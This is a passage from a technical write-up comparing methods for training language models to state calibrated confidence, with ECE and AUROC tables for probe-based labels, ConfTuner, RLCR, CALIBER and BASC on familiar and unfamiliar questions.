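A variant labels every response with the average probe score for its question. Training the probe still requires an answer key, but the finished model states its confidence without the probe. The table compares label sources for Qwen3-14B. "New" is the average over three other sets of factual questions.

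| Confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, new | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original statement | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.825 | 0.715 |
| Original, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.825 | 0.714 |
| Trained on success rates | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Trained on agreement | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.876 | 0.753 |
| Trained on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.928 | 0.783 |
| Trained on average probe scores | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.930 | 0.785 |

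Agreement did about as well as success rates here, even though it needs no answer key. On a second model, Ministral-3-8B, it was better calibrated on new questions. Agreement is weaker when the model repeats the same error, but in this experiment that weakness did not outweigh the other differences between the labels.

The probe's advantage is more surprising, because success rates estimated accuracy on the practice questions more closely than the probe did. The researchers suggest that a model can learn the probe's scores because they come from information already in its internal state, whereas success rates also reflect variation that the state does not encode and that the model can only memorise question by question. To test this, they built hybrid labels that combined the ranking from one method with the numerical values from the other. Using the success-rate ranking left the ECE on new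 questions at 0.233, while using the probe's ranking lowered it to 0.145. Most of the benefit therefore came from the probe's ranking of the questions, which fits the explanation but does not prove it.

ConfTuner trains only the final confidence figure, using a penalty based on the Brier score. It ranked new answers better than Probe-SD, with an AUROC of 0.815, but its final figure sometimes contradicted the confidence stated in its reasoning. Among responses that gave both, the two differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD.

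The probe did not remove the problem of repeated errors. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, the researchers asked each question with the options in four orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer all four times, the probe gave that answer an average score of 0.67, and the trained model's confidence also stayed high.

### Performance on unfamiliar tasks

Most of these methods give less accurate confidence estimates when the questions differ from the training questions. The table compares each trained model on familiar and unfamiliar questions, and gives the untrained model's stated confidence on the same unfamiliar questions.

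| Method and model | ECE, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar | Untrained ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, unfamiliar | Untrained AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen3-8B | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.469 | 0.824 | 0.694 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT and RLCR, Qwen3-8B | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.469 | 0.863 | 0.713 | 0.657 |
| CALIBER, Cohere 7B | 0.028 | 0.157 | 0.472 | 0.806 | 0.688 | 0.646 |
| CALIBER, Cohere 30B | 0.022 | 0.178 | 0.478 | 0.797 | 0.754 | 0.602 |
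| Average probe scores, Qwen3-14B | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.542 | 0.930 | 0.785 | 0.715 |

Every trained model was still much better calibrated on unfamiliar questions than its untrained version. The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the models and questions differ. The probe-trained model was trained on one set of factual questions and tested on others, while the models in the first four rows were trained on mathematics and tested mostly on factual questions. The probe itself did less well on the larger change from trivia to MATH-500, where its ranking of answers held up but its numerical estimates were no longer well calibrated.

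The CALIBER averages hide large differences between test sets. The 30B model's ECE was 0.025 on GPQA, almost the same as on familiar problems, but 0.399 on SimpleQA. Both Cohere models answered only about 5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, after training on problems that they usually solved. Always stating 5% confidence would have given a Brier score of about 0.05 on SimpleQA, better than the 7B model's 0.163 and the 30B model's 0.214, but an operator would have to know how hard the questions were to choose that number. The same change in difficulty hurt the probe-trained model, which was right on about 70% of its practice questions but only 7% of a SimpleQA test.

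Cacioli's rescued Gemma model also ranked answers less well on MMLU (AUROC 0.616) than on trivia (0.774). Its MMLU accuracy appeared to rise from 54.2% to 77.4%, which is hard to believe after training on trivia alone. The trained model wrote its answers in a different format that required a different scoring program, and Cacioli lists the format as one possible cause.

BASC's calibration also worsened when the set of maths problems changed. Its ECE rose from 0.046 to 0.095 with the learned score and from 0.045 to 0.140 with token probability. The token-probability version did worse than the uncorrected probabilities, which had an ECE of 0.101, because the relation between token probability and agreement had changed. Vote shares from fresh samples do not depend on practice questions, and they had a lower ECE than every one-pass method across these tests.

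An operator can repair the part of the damage that affects the scale by repeating BASC's second step on the new task. In these experiments, that step took only two answers to each of 200 questions. It needs no answer key, but it moves confidence only towards how often the model's answers agree, not how often they are correct. If a few hundred questions with known answers are available for the new task, it is better to use those, especially for factual questions, where the answer key roughly halved the calibration error.
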